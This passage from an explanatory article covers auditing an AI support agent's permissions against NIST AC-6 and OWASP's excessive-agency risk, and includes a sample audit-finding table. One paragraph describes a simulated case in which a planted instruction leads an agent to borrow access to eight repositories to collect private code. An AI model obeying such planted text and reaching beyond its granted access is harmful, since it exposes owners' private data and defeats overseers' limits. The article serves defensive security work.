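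This has an advantage for the shop over a plain audit of unused permissions. If the owner wrongly accepted a proposal to remove the archive permission from the baseline but left it within the agent's limits, the assistant could borrow it in December and would lose some time instead of failing.

Adding permissions is riskier than removing them. Suppose θ is 10 and n is 50, and the order system times out so often that the assistant borrows bulk export in 10 of 50 tasks. The audit would then propose making that permission permanent. Parkinson and colleagues say an owner reviews recurring use because it is evidence of operational need but not of safety. Here the use is caused by timeouts, so it isn't good evidence of need either, and the owner would have to notice that.

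Nobody has tested the proposal. In its worked example, a planted instruction directs one agent to collect private code. The agent borrows access to eight repositories before the budget blocks the ninth, and the owner receives a single request covering 22 repositories. The system's ban on dangerous combinations, not the budget, stops the leak. The example comes from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose to make the behaviour visible. They leave the values of θ and n to future research, and warn that owners could approve additions that each look reasonable but together grant too much access.

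### What an audit finding should record

A finding should let another auditor repeat the comparison and let the owner see what could break. For the support assistant, it could read:

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, owner and purpose | Support assistant, its named owner, and a dated statement of its duties |
| Granted set and source | Scopes and roles, from the token records and each service's settings |
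| Reachable set and source | 20 permissions, from the scope lists, the user's rights, the tool servers and their credentials |
| Exercised set and source | 5 permissions, from the service logs, the gateway and the agent's traces |
| Needed set and source | 6 permissions, from the owner's statement and staged tasks |
| Window | 90 days and 1,200 tasks, with any change of model, prompt or tools |
| Unit | One operation on one class of resource, with export counted separately |
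| Baseline | gmail.readonly with gmail.compose for mail, and the date of Google's scope list |
| Unattributed calls | One sent message, so 15 unused permissions or possibly 14 |
| Excess | 14 permissions, of which 1 is unavoidable under Gmail's scopes |
| Shortfall risk | Archive due in December, and two or three refund reversals a year |
| Tests and next review | Results of each test, permissions restored and why, and the date of the next review |

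The entry for needed permissions is the most likely to be wrong, so the finding should name whoever listed them. If nobody has, the auditor should report 15 unused permissions and leave the entry for excess permissions blank.

The evidence also has to be good enough to support the entries. Microsoft lists what an agent's logs should capture, including the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action and the user it acted for. The logs should also include identifiers that link a tool call to what happened in the service behind it. With those identifiers, the shop could have determined who or what sent the message.

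### What NIST and OWASP require

Control AC-6 in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, requires least privilege for users. The text reproduced in STIGViewer's *Least Privilege* also includes "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent with delegated access. NIST's discussion of the control extends the principle to system processes.

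AC-6(7), an enhancement of AC-6, requires an organisation to review the privileges assigned to the roles or classes of users it selects, at a frequency it chooses, "to validate the need for such privileges" (STIGViewer, *Review of User Privileges*). The organisation must then "reassign or remove privileges, if necessary, to correctly reflect organizational mission and business needs".

The control doesn't require usage evidence. NIST says that because needs change, the review should determine whether the reason for assigning a privilege is still valid. A signed statement from the owner might therefore satisfy the control without a log, while a log alone wouldn't establish whether the privilege is still needed. The organisation also chooses which roles to review, so it could leave out its agents.

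OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists excessive agency as LLM06 among its 2025 risks for applications built on language models. It traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Its example, which is close to the shop's situation, is an assistant that summarises a user's mail through an extension that can also send messages. OWASP's remedies are an extension that can only read mail, a read-only OAuth scope, and a user who reviews and sends each message.

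OWASP also recommends logging what extensions do, to notice undesirable actions and limit the damage, but it doesn't recommend comparing those logs with the permissions granted.
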